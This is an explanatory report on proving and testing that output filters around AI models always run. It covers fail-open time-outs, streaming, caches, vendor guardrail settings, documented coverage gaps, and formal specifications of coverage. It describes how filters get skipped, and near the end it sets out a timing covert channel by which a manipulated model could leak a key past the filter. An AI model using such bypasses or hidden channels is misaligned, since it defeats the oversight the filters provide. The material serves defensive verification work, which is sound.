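# Formally Verifying That Output Filters and Other Safeguards Are Always Applied in AI Systems

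## What does it mean to verify that an output filter is applied?

An output filter is a program that examines what an AI model has written and then allows, changes or blocks it. Companies that run chat assistants place these filters between the model and the user to stop text such as weapon-making instructions or other people's personal data. The filter is often a smaller AI model that classifies text, and it is one kind of guardrail, a term for any check around a model. When a developer reports that a filter catches 99 of every 100 harmful replies, the figure covers only replies that the filter received. The filter cannot stop a reply that never reaches it, and whether every reply in the running service does reach it depends on the servers, error handlers, caches and settings around the model.

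Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property, using a computer to check the proof or search every case. For an output filter, the property is that nothing leaves the system unless the filter has checked it.

### Coverage, identity and accuracy

A company that says "we filter our outputs" could mean any of three things, and its service can satisfy any one of them without satisfying the other two.

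Coverage is the claim that the filter runs before every release, on every route. A release happens when output takes effect outside the system, such as when text appears on a user's screen, a file changes or a tool runs. Coverage fails if, for example, the filter is slow and the server sends the reply unchecked after waiting two seconds. Any release without the check is a bypass, whether an error, an outage or an attack caused it.

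Identity is the claim that the filter that ran has the same code, version and configuration as the declared one. If an update fails on one server in twenty, or an engineer loosens a threshold for a test and forgets to restore it, every reply still goes through a filter, but some go through a different filter from the one the company evaluated and described to its customers.

Accuracy is how often the filter classifies outputs correctly when it runs. An accuracy failure occurs, for example, when the right filter checks a harmful reply in a rare language and lets it through.

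A filter that allows every output can still have perfect coverage and perfect identity. A proof of coverage therefore doesn't show how much harmful text gets through, but it does show that a good filter won't fail because outputs bypass it.

### A chat service with five routes

Consider a chat service with one model and one output filter. Output can leave it by five routes.

On the ordinary route, the model finishes its reply, the server passes the whole text to the filter, and the user receives the text if the filter allows it. To reduce waiting, the service also streams replies, sending a few words at a time while the model is still writing. The filter then has to work on fragments, and the service cannot take back a fragment that is already on the user's screen. On the retry route, the filter does not answer within its time limit, and an error handler tries again. If the second attempt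 also times out, a fail-closed service blocks the reply and a fail-open service lets it through. On the cached route, the server sends a stored answer because another user has already asked the same question, so the model does not run. The model's output can also be a tool call, an instruction such as sending an email or deleting a file, which another program carries out without any user needing to read it.

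An engineer explaining this service to a colleague would probably describe the ordinary route correctly, but there could still be four other routes that bypass the filter.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers faced much the same difficulty half a century ago in protecting files rather than filtering replies. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel what that would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's answer. It addressed the threat of a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at data they have no right to. The defence was a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

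Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could change it. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it always works correctly. He then applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. However, to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself were counted as the checking mechanism, it would fail the third requirement, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

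The reference monitor idea is not limited to files. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *general reference monitor concept* that covers any mechanism that enforces a constraint. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, defines a "front-end security filter" as a process that applies a security policy to data before the data leave the system, which is also a fair description of an output filter.

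In the chat service, "always invoked" means coverage of all five routes. "Tamper-proof" means that no user, model or tool can alter the filter or switch it off, which identity also requires. Smallness is harder to achieve, since nobody can completely analyse a classifier with billions of parameters. Engineers can instead verify a gate, a short piece of code that holds each output until the classifier has returned "allow". Coverage then depends on the gate, while accuracy depends on the classifier.

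Recent work on AI agents, systems in which a model calls tools to carry out a task, returns to Anderson's 1972 criteria. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the monitor must sit outside the model, because a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the hostile text it should control. It adds that the monitor must also cover every path. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measures its own monitor for tool calls against the criteria and concedes that it is only partly tamper-proof. The monitor's small, analysable component is a pattern matcher that an attacker can get around. This admission is useful because it is easy to call something a "reference monitor" without showing that it meets the criteria. The US federal catalogue of security controls still includes the three criteria almost unchanged, but according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the control appears in none of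 the baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

### Complete mediation

The requirement that a check always runs is also known as complete mediation. It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and it requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle applies during normal operation and also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, where designers forget it. The retry route is a case of recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the system has to update what it remembers whenever the rules change. A cached reply is a remembered result of this kind. If the filter allowed a reply in March and the company tightened the filter in June, the system still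 sends the stored copy.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, applies to time-outs. They advised designers to grant access only when it is explicitly permitted, not whenever there is no reason to refuse it. A server can be built to send a reply only if the filter returns "allow", or to send it unless the filter returns "block". The two designs behave identically as long as the filter answers. If it stops answering, the first server sends nothing, so users complain and somebody repairs it. The second keeps sending unchecked text, and quite possibly nobody notices.

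### The trusted computing base

Any guarantee about the gate also depends on the rest of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. The Orange Book's *Glossary* adds that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, so a wrong setting can break the guarantee even when the code is correct.

The contents of the trusted computing base depend on the claim being verified. For coverage in a fail-closed chat service, it includes the gate, the operating system, the processor, the compiler that translated the gate's source code and the configuration that routes output through the gate. It excludes the classifier's judgement, because a wrong "allow" is a failure of accuracy rather than coverage. Anderson concluded that if the check does not apply to some programs, those programs become part of the security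 apparatus and must meet the same demands. A cache server that can write directly to the user's screen is therefore in the trusted computing base, along with any bugs it has. Removing that direct connection takes the server out of the trusted computing base.

### Proof and testing

Suppose the company sends its service 10,000 prompts and confirms from the logs that the filter ran every time. If the filter never timed out that day, the engineers have learned nothing about the retry route. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the general reason: mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, since normal use does not try that path. Hiring attackers helps less than one might hope. Anderson pointed out that when such a team breaks in, it has revealed a flaw, and when it fails, the security of the system is simply unknown. (No team he knew of had failed.)

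The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, because one can try them all.

Formal verification of coverage gets close to that exception. A chat service can produce endlessly many texts, but their content hardly matters for coverage, so the engineer's model can record only where each text is, such as at the filter or on its way to the user. Five routes and three filter results (allow, block, no response) make fifteen combinations. A search program can check every one, including the case in which the filter does not respond and the error handler sends the text anyway, however rarely that happens in practice. Retry counters and simultaneous users quickly multiply the cases. For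 systems too large to search, engineers write a proof that covers all cases at once, and a proof checker checks each step.

The proof is about a model of the system, and the model may leave something out. If the engineer forgot the cached route, the proof still succeeds but doesn't cover cached replies. Anderson therefore asked for both a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the built system corresponds to it. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) sorts the failures into invalid proofs, properties that differ from what people wanted, and assumptions that turn out false. One of its examples is a set of programs that pad a line of text to a given width. The programmers had proved a fact about the number of characters, but users wanted text that lined up on the screen, and in some scripts lines with the same number of characters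 can have different widths.

For output filters, the assumption that most needs scrutiny is that the filter covers every output. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agents' actions and proves that if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate to release it, then every run has the desired properties. The theorem has substance, since proving it exposed two real bugs in the gate. But *Stop Means Stop* relies on engineering measures, rather than a proof, to ensure that its condition, called complete mediation, holds.

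An experiment from April 2026 gives some idea of how much these caveats matter in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a compression library whose core algorithms came with proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An AI agent ran the code about 105 million times on hostile inputs and found no memory faults in the library's own code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in a file parser that nobody had proved anything about, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. The experiment covered one library over one weekend, and this kind of testing can miss bugs.

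The proof checker must also be trusted. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits presented a bogus proof, which Lean displayed as correct because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Computer Things had called such faults far rarer than the other ways in which verified code fails. That may well still be true, but a careful list of the trusted computing base now has to include the checker and its version.

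### Why coverage is easier to formalise than harmlessness

It is hard to prove directly that the service never releases anything harmful, without relying on a filter, because that property is hard to write down. The same paragraph on the toxicity of a household chemical could help a worried parent or a poisoner, and any harm would happen later and somewhere else. Computer Things observes that hard-to-express properties tend to involve human concepts, and harm is surely a human concept.

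Coverage concerns events inside software. The filter must return "allow" for an output before the server releases that output. The trace, which is the ordered record of events in a run, is therefore enough to determine at the moment of release whether a violation has occurred. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for AI agents, explains that a monitor that can only release or refuse must decide immediately, so it can enforce only properties whose violation can be determined from the trace up to that point. By contrast, whether an agent's action is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance.

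This distinction applies even to monitors with machine-checked cores. In *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system for agents that runs a verified core written in Lean, the monitor checks that an approval exists and that each approval gets used up. The proof does not cover whether the reviewer was right to approve. Coverage also raises difficulties, such as deciding what counts as a release when text streams out in fragments, but engineers can settle these by choosing a definition.

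### An open problem in AI governance

Regulators face the same problem from outside the company. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions relevant to AI regulation, separates verification from assessment. Assessment evaluates a system's performance or effects, while verification checks whether the system complies with a specific requirement. Under this distinction, a filter's accuracy is mostly a matter for assessment, and its coverage and identity are matters for verification.

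They describe formal methods as "largely untested" on advanced AI models, and many such methods become prohibitively complex at that size. That judgement is about proofs of how a neural network responds to its inputs. It applies only weakly to proofs of coverage, which are about the far smaller program around the network. They also observe that a product like ChatGPT is a collection of models, input filters and output filters that changes throughout its life. This does apply to coverage, so a finding about last month's system may not hold for today's.

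Reuel and colleagues write that regulators may want to ensure that measures such as output filters apply to models in safety-critical settings. This may require ways to audit running systems, and it is an open question how to enforce that filters are attached to those models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that, after something has gone wrong, an inspector would have to ask whether the model is open to misuse because somebody removed its safeguards through further training or because the intended safeguards fall short. Removal resembles a failure of identity, while inadequate safeguards are a failure of accuracy, and the two need different remedies.

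A regulator should require more than that a filter be "attached" to the model, though, because a filter that checks ordinary replies but never checks cached ones also meets that description.

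## How do filters get skipped in running services, and can testing find the gaps?

An attached filter can still miss outputs for ordinary reasons. Cloud companies describe several in their product manuals, because customers who build on a filter need to know when it won't run. News reports and AI companies' disclosures have revealed other gaps.

### When the filter doesn't answer

Microsoft's Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models with a built-in content filter. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft. The reply arrives with status code 200, the web's standard code for success. The only sign that filtering was skipped is an error entry inside the response with the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that reads only the status code and the text will show this reply to the user like any other. Microsoft advises developers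 to check for the error entry, which leaves each customer to detect skipped filtering. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* already described this behaviour.

Google made a similar choice for Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and replies. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform fails open, skipping the screening and continuing with the request, if Model Armor is unreachable, suffers an internal error or doesn't operate in that region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened text. However, the integration fails closed when a request names a template (a stored filter configuration) that doesn't exist in the region, so that request fails.

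Services fail open to stay available. A fail-closed service goes down whenever its filter does, and for a chatbot that tracks parcels, the protection may not justify the outages. But time-outs cluster when servers are busiest, and Akka's *Streaming and flow control*, a software vendor's guide, argues that a check which fails open therefore stops enforcing under exactly the load that makes enforcement matter. The filter itself doesn't determine whether a service fails open. LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests from applications to model providers, can call the same Model Armor, and by default it fails the request if Model Armor returns an error.

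### Text that leaves before the verdict

Streaming can create a gap even when the filter is working. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The default mode holds back each piece of a reply until the filter has scanned it. An optional asynchronous mode sends each piece immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later pieces if the scan finds something. AWS says the default mode has better "accuracy", but this report would call the difference coverage, because the asynchronous mode releases text that the filter hasn't yet judged.

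Microsoft offers the same option and, according to its *Content streaming*, guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In the sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words stream out, and then a message covering characters 65 to 1,056 reports protected material and ends the stream. By then the customer's program has the text. Microsoft recommends that the application redact what it has already displayed. This may help if the user hasn't read the text yet, but it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

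Developers have a reason to accept this, because checking before release makes replies slower and jerkier. Microsoft estimates that each point at which a guardrail runs adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, lists a fix that users have reported, which is to switch the Azure output filter from its default mode to the asynchronous one. A developer who does this fixes the slow display but also loses the check before release, quite possibly without telling whoever is responsible for safety. The security company F5 instead has its gateway hold the whole reply until processing finishes, and concedes that this breaks the live typing effect users expect.

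### Routes that nobody connected

A company usually sells one model through several products and must connect its safeguards to each one. In January 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, faced an outcry over images in which women and children had been digitally undressed. It first restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still made images for people without a subscription. On X, according to TechSpot, the restriction applied to free users only when they replied publicly to Grok, and image editing remained available on the desktop site and in the app.

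On 14 January X announced new measures against undressing real people in images, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Matthews (2026) observed in the *Washington Times* that the announcement didn't mention the separate Grok website. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, told *Wired* that the website still produced nudity that Grok on X would not.

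The first restriction was a paywall rather than an output filter, and it is unclear from these reports what mechanism enforced the second. Reporters at *The Verge* could still edit images the day after the announcement, which may have been due to an accuracy failure or a slow roll-out. But the difference between X and the standalone products is a coverage gap regardless, and improving the safeguard on X would not have closed it.

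In a smaller case from December 2025, a filter apparently worked through one route to a model but not through another. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, told a Microsoft support forum that he had attached a filter to a model, built an agent on that model and tried to trigger every category of the filter, but the agent replied normally each time. A support moderator answered that the filter triggered in the "Try it out" interface but not when an agent called the same model, and suggested that the agent path might not be enforcing it. This is one thread with a tentative diagnosis, so it can't show how common the fault was. It does show why checking a filter in a test interface is a poor substitute for checking it in the product, since the two reach the model by separate routes.

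Filters also miss whole types of content. Microsoft's filter doesn't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Google's integration doesn't screen prompts or replies that contain documents such as PDFs. Google Cloud lists only one Model Armor integration with another Google service that does.

Filters in gateway software can also be configured without checking the model's output. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a guardrail that checks only user input by default, leaving the model's output unchecked until an engineer changes a setting. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* warns that a guardrail inspects no traffic until a separate configuration entry attaches it to something, so a correctly defined guardrail can appear in the configuration and do nothing.

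### Settings, exemptions and later edits

Some settings leave the filter running but stop it from blocking anything. Google's project-wide "floor settings" for Gemini start in an inspect-only mode when a customer turns them on from the command line. This mode detects violations but lets them through. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar "detect mode" for trying out a guardrail before deploying it. A trial period is sensible, but operators can forget to end it and turn on blocking. The mistake is easy to miss because the filter still produces a verdict for every output, even though the server releases the text regardless.

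Other settings swap one filter for another. Google calls its floor settings a minimum baseline, yet a template named in a request overrides them. Microsoft says that on Azure, a request can name its own guardrail to replace the one assigned to the model, and an agent's guardrail overrides the model's. Identity fails if the security team evaluated a strict configuration but a product team's requests name a looser one.

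Companies also exempt some traffic on purpose. Microsoft, for example, lets approved customers turn off its content filters. The claim "every output passes the filter" is false for those customers, so an accurate coverage claim would have to list the exemptions.

The largest documented gap was at Anthropic, which runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's August 2026 risk report, says the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

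The same risk report describes incomplete monitoring of AI agents. According to the blog rud.is (2026), roughly half of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) from agent software reached a monitor that reads both prompt and completion. There were also simple ways to disable the monitoring, which Anthropic detailed only in an unredacted version. This monitoring feeds human review, at about 50 cases a week, so it isn't a filter in the sense used here, but as with a filter, it matters which traffic it reaches. The report covers events up to 15 July 2026 (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and Anthropic may have changed the arrangements since.

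The remaining cause is a change to the text after the check. After the filter approves a reply in English, another program may translate it or fill a blank in it with a customer's records, so the text that goes out is not the text the filter checked. A server can detect such changes by comparing a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the approved text with the hash of the text it is about to send. Developers may also wrongly expect Model Armor to mask sensitive data, such as card numbers, in the replies they send. Model Armor can mask this data, but in Google's integration the masked version never returns to the platform. The platform stops the reply in blocking mode and sends the original in inspect-only mode.

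### Three ways to measure coverage

The simplest test is to send something that the filter must catch. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless test file, called EICAR, that every scanner should report as a virus. For an output filter, engineers can pick a meaningless string, add a rule that blocks it and make it appear in replies on every route. If the string reaches the user, that route has a gap. A meaningless string works better than a harmful request because a classifier can misjudge a harmful reply, and the tester then can't tell whether the filter made a mistake or was skipped.

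The string has to come from the model's side of the system, but the model may refuse to repeat it, or a separate check on prompts may block it on the way in. Engineers can avoid both problems in a test copy of the service by replacing the model with a small program that always returns the string. If the rule for the string is in a simple blocklist and the real judgement comes from a classifier, a blocked string shows that the blocklist ran, but the classifier could still be disconnected.

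Test requests that the filter should allow reveal almost nothing about whether it is always applied. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, warns that a normal reply doesn't prove that screening ran, because Google's platform can skip it. Promptfoo's test for harmless prompts passes whenever the service reports no violation, so it would also pass with the filter switched off. Its ready-made tests for this integration currently cover blocked prompts but not blocked replies, so a team that ran only those would test only the input filter.

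Fault injection means breaking a component on purpose and watching how the rest of the system responds. To test a filter, engineers disable it in a test copy of the service and send requests along every route. A fail-closed service releases nothing, so any reply that gets out proves that a fail-open path exists. This lets engineers find the path without waiting for a real outage.

The result of a test can depend on the kind of fault, because different code may handle a refused connection, a late answer and a garbled one. In blocking mode, Google's integration still reports configuration errors such as missing permissions, so a tester who disables the filter by removing a permission will see an error and may wrongly conclude that the service fails closed. During an outage, however, the request continues. Cloud customers also can't easily run this test. They can't switch off a filter inside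 the provider's data centre, so they mostly have to rely on the manual.

Log matching examines real traffic instead of test traffic. The service gives each output an identifier and records every release in one log and every filter verdict in another. A program then pairs the entries, and any release without a verdict is a bypass. The program should also confirm that the verdict was "allow", that it came before the release, that the hashes match and that the filter's version was the declared one. These checks catch inspect-only modes, asynchronous filtering, later edits and overridden settings, all of which leave a verdict in the log. For streamed text, Microsoft's asynchronous responses include a running count of the characters the filter has fully checked, which a program can compare with the number displayed.

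Services need to record incomplete checks separately, because a log with only "violation" and "no violation" entries will show an outage as "no violation". Model Armor's direct interface reports whether each filter ran successfully, and Promptfoo recommends treating partial, failed and skipped runs as indeterminate rather than clean.

Log matching can miss a forgotten route that skips the log as well as the filter. If the cache server in the chat service sends stored replies straight to users, it may write to neither log, and the two will still match. Engineers should therefore record releases at the outermost point they control, such as the network equipment that all traffic crosses, rather than in the program that calls the filter. They also have to decide what counts as a release. A comparison across all of Anthropic's traffic would have found 133 million exchanges without a verdict only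 if its designer had counted contractors' conversations.

### What 100,000 clean probes show

Suppose engineers send n probes, chosen at random from the kind of requests the service normally receives, and find no bypass. Let p be the true bypass rate, the share of releases that the filter doesn't check. The chance that one probe finds no bypass is 1 − p. If the probes are independent, the chance that all n find none is (1 − p)^n.

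The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 100,000 clean probes, the bound is 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found a bypass at least 95% of the time.

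This result is useful, but a service that sends 10 million replies a day could still release 300 of them unchecked every day without exceeding the bound. The engineers would need 3 million clean probes to lower the bound to one in a million, and 3 billion to lower it to one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that probes detect every bypass they encounter. If they detect only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

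Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because filter outages affect many requests at once. If a fail-open service's filter goes down for ten minutes in a 30-day month and traffic is steady, about 0.00023 of all replies go out unchecked, nearly eight times the bound. If the engineers send all 100,000 probes in one four-hour session, the chance that the session overlaps the outage is about 0.6%, so they will almost certainly see no failures and report a wrong bound. If they spread the same probes evenly over the month, about 23 would fall within the outage. For this kind of fault, the length of the test matters more than the number of probes, and fault injection would find the fault in minutes.

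### Routes that an attacker can choose

Even a perfectly conducted random test measures only the average bypass rate over ordinary requests, and an attacker's rate can be far higher. Suppose the filter never runs on a certain combination of events, such as a retry in the middle of a streamed reply that ends in a tool call, and that ordinary traffic produces this combination once in 10 million requests. The chance that 100,000 random probes hit it even once is about 1%. Having seen no bypasses, the engineers would correctly report an average rate below 3 in 100,000, but an attacker who had learned to produce the combination at will would bypass the filter every time.

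The Anthropic case has the same structure but didn't require an attacker. During those eleven months, probes sent only through the company's public products could all have found no failures. However many were sent, they would not have revealed that the blocking classifiers checked nothing on the feedback platforms.

Engineers can improve on random sampling by testing each route separately. With 3,000 clean probes on a route, the bound on that route's skip rate is 0.1%, however rarely ordinary users take it. But ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the reply is streamed, whether it comes from the cache and whether the filter is up, make 1,024 combinations, and testing each with 3,000 probes takes about 3 million. If the software always behaves the same way in a given combination, one probe per combination is enough to check every case.

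Testers can list only the conditions they think of. An attacker may look for others, and a programmer may add one next week. A proof addresses whether a bypass can happen at all, rather than how often it happens. It covers rare cases as well as common ones, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a rare one. The attacker has to find something that the proof's model of the system gets wrong, and testing can help find such errors. For example, if the proof assumes that the server blocks a reply when the filter times out, an engineer can make the real filter time out and check whether the server blocks the reply.

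## How can "every output passes the filter" be stated precisely?

"Every output passes the filter" is too vague to prove. It might mean that the filter ran at some point, that it allowed this particular text, or that it allowed the text under the current settings. Engineers can state it precisely as a rule about the order of events, a claim about paths through the system, or a claim about what the model can influence. A service can satisfy one of these and violate another.

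### A rule about the order of events

When the chat service answers a user called Ana on the ordinary route, its trace contains three events in order: the model writes a reply, the filter passes it for Ana, and the server releases it to Ana. The simplest coverage rule is that whenever the server releases text y to recipient c, the filter has already passed the same y for the same c. Past-time temporal logic, a notation for claims about what has happened so far, expresses this in one line:

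□ ( release(y, c) → ◆ pass(y, c) )

The square □ means "at every step of the trace". The arrow means that if the event on its left occurs, the condition on its right must hold. The filled diamond ◆ means "at some earlier step". Here y stands for any text and c for any recipient.

The rule should include the recipient because a filter might allow a drug dosage for a hospital's pharmacists but block it for a children's homework app. A recipient can also be a program, such as the mail server that carries out a tool call.

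The rule doesn't mention routes, so it also applies to a sixth route that a programmer adds next year, as long as "release" includes whatever that route does. Defining "release" that broadly is hard. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In a chat service, these hidden ways might include push notifications, automatic conversation titles and crash reports that quote the reply.

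### Four faults and their repairs

If y is a reply number rather than the text itself, the filter can pass reply 4471, another program can translate it into French, and the server can release the translation without breaking the rule. Engineers prevent this by attaching the verdict to a hash of the exact bytes checked. The condition becomes ◆ pass(hash(b), c), where b is the bytes about to be released. Even a harmless edit, such as adding a footer, now breaks the match, so the server has to make all its edits before the check. If the filter reads the conversation as well as the reply, the hash should cover both, because a reply like "Yes, mix those two" is fine in a conversation about paint but may be unsafe in one about cleaning products. For a tool call, the hash should cover the tool's name and every argument.

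A verdict can also go stale. The rule as it stands still accepts the cached reply's verdict from March after the company has tightened the filter in June. The repair needs another operator, "since". The formula "φ since ψ" means that ψ happened at an earlier step and that φ has held at every later step, up to and including the present one. If each verdict records the policy version v that produced it, the server can require

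¬withdraw(v) since pass(hash(b), c, v)

where ¬ means "not" and withdraw(v) is the event of the company withdrawing version v. In words, the company has not withdrawn the version since the filter passed the text.

This still leaves a hole. Suppose one server misses the June update and passes a reply under the old version in July. The company withdrew that version before the verdict rather than after it, so the condition holds. A better approach is to define current(v) as true from the moment the company activates version v until it withdraws it, and to require

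current(v) since pass(hash(b), c, v)

The July verdict now fails, because version v isn't current when the server tries to release the text. This requires policy changes to appear in the same trace as the releases. Schneider handles file permissions this way, treating the granting and removal of rights as events alongside the file accesses.

A third fault is reuse. An agent asks to pay a supplier £50, the filter passes the request, and after a network error the agent's software sends the same payment ten times. Each payment matches the one verdict. To prevent this, the filter gives each pass a unique number n, and every release has to use up a number:

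□ ( release(b, c, n) → ∃v ( current(v) since pass(n, hash(b), c, v) ) ∧ ¬◆ used(n) )

Here ∃v means "for some version v", ∧ means "and", and used(n) is any release under number n. Single-use passes make sense for payments and emails. Repeating text on a screen rarely does harm, so a company could let cached replies share a pass while the version stays current. The pass still names a recipient, so the filter must either check a cached reply again for each new user or issue a pass for a group, such as all adult users.

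The last fault occurs when the filter returns no result. The rule is already fail-closed because it requires a pass. The fail-open version, □ ( release(b, c) → ¬◆ block(hash(b), c) ), requires only that the filter hasn't blocked the text. But the fail-closed rule can still allow unapproved text through if the wrong code can record a pass, such as an error handler that records one whenever the filter reports no violation. The definition of "pass" must therefore require that the filter finished reading the text and returned "allow".

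The retry route needs a further condition if the classifier's verdicts can vary between attempts. Suppose the classifier misses a certain harmful reply one time in ten, and the error handler wrongly retries after a block as well as after a time-out. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one returns "allow" is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The rule is still satisfied in that case, because the classifier did pass the reply. Adding ¬◆ block(hash(b), c, v) to the condition makes a block final while version v is current.

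### Paths that avoid the gate

Engineers can also state coverage without mentioning time. They draw a graph with a point for every component that handles text and an arrow wherever one component can pass text to another, and then delete the filter. If a path still leads from the model to any place where text is released, output can leave unchecked along that path.

The point to delete from the diagram is the gate, where the server holds the original text until the classifier returns a verdict. In many services, the server sends the classifier a copy of the text and releases the original itself. Deleting the classifier would leave the path from model to server to user intact, so the test would report a gap in a sound service. The diagram also has to show the server's code before the gate and after it as separate points.

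Deleting the gate breaks the ordinary route in the chat service, as it should. A path survives on the streaming route if fragments go straight from the model to the screen, on the retry route if the error handler can send a saved copy of the draft, and on the tool route if the program that runs tools takes its instructions directly from the model. A path also survives through the cache if it stores drafts before they reach the gate. If the cache stores only approved replies, the test finds no gap, even though a stored reply may carry a verdict from March. The test can't detect stale or reused verdicts because the diagram contains no dates.

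These paths follow data, meaning the text itself. Engineers can also follow control, the order in which a program runs its instructions. In a control-flow graph, each point is a block of instructions, with arrows to the blocks that can run next. One block *dominates* another if every path from the program's start to the second block goes through the first. Coverage then requires the "allow" branch after the filter check to dominate every release. Dominance by the check alone is not enough, because a program in inspect-only mode calls the filter before every release and then releases the text whatever the verdict.

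The two tests can disagree. Suppose a program runs the filter on a summary of a long reply and, if the summary passes, sends the full reply. The "allow" branch dominates the release, but the filter never checked the full reply. A program that checks the first fragment of a stream and then sends the rest in a loop has the same fault. Conversely, a fail-closed server may respond to a time-out with a fixed apology. The dominance test flags this release because no check dominates it, although none of the text came from the model. Program-analysis tools can run both tests, and a team that runs only the dominance test is likely to miss errors like the unchecked full reply.

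A test that follows copies of the model's text misses indirect influence. If the server sends one of two fixed messages depending on what the model wrote, none of that text reaches the user, but it still determines which message the user reads.

### What the model can influence

The strictest way to define coverage is that the model may influence the user only through the filter. This definition builds on *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. One party is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second later sees. The test is to compare a run of the system with the same run without any of the first party's actions. If the second party can tell the runs apart, information has flowed to it from the first.

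Plain noninterference is too strict a requirement between a model and its user, since the model is supposed to affect what the user reads. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) addresses the same problem in a device that encrypts network messages. Messages arrive in plain text on the device's "Red" side and leave from its "Black" side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network has to read the address. The device can't work if Red is forbidden to influence Black, but allowing all such influence would permit any leak. The designers therefore want an intransitive policy, in which Red may influence the encryption unit and the unit may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. The coverage claim is the same policy with the model in place of Red, the filter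 in place of the encryption unit, and the user in place of Black.

To define such a policy exactly, Rushby adopted an idea from Haigh and Young, which is to remove only those actions that no permitted intermediary could have passed on. The procedure works backwards through a sequence of actions and keeps a list of the parties whose actions can still reach the user. At first the list contains only the user. An action stays in the sequence if the policy lets its author directly influence someone on the list, and the author then joins the list. All other actions go. The system is secure if, for every sequence of actions α,

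view(α, user) = view(purge(α, user), user)

where view is what the user sees after the sequence and purge is the removal procedure.

Suppose the model writes reply 1, the filter passes it, and the model then writes reply 2. Working backwards, the procedure removes the writing of reply 2, because the model may not influence the user directly and the filter did nothing afterwards. It keeps the filter's action and adds the filter to the list, so it also keeps the writing of reply 1. The user must therefore see the same thing whether or not the model has written reply 2. If the screen shows a running word count for the unfinished reply, the service fails the test.

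The trace rule misses such leaks. Many servers send small "still working" signals to stop a connection from closing while a user waits. If the server sends one after each word the model writes, the gaps between signals depend on the model, and an attacker who has manipulated the model can use them as a code. With four distinguishable gap lengths, each gap carries two bits, so 64 gaps can transmit a 128-bit encryption key. The filter may then block the whole reply, in which case the trace will contain no release even though the key has leaked. Billing totals, error codes and the size of encrypted network traffic can also carry information.

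The information-flow definition covers such signals only if the model of the system includes them in what the user sees. Rushby criticises an older access-control model for this kind of omission. It controlled the flow of information through the files it included but not through the tables that held its own permissions. Similarly, a proof about a chat service does not cover timing if its model leaves out the clock.

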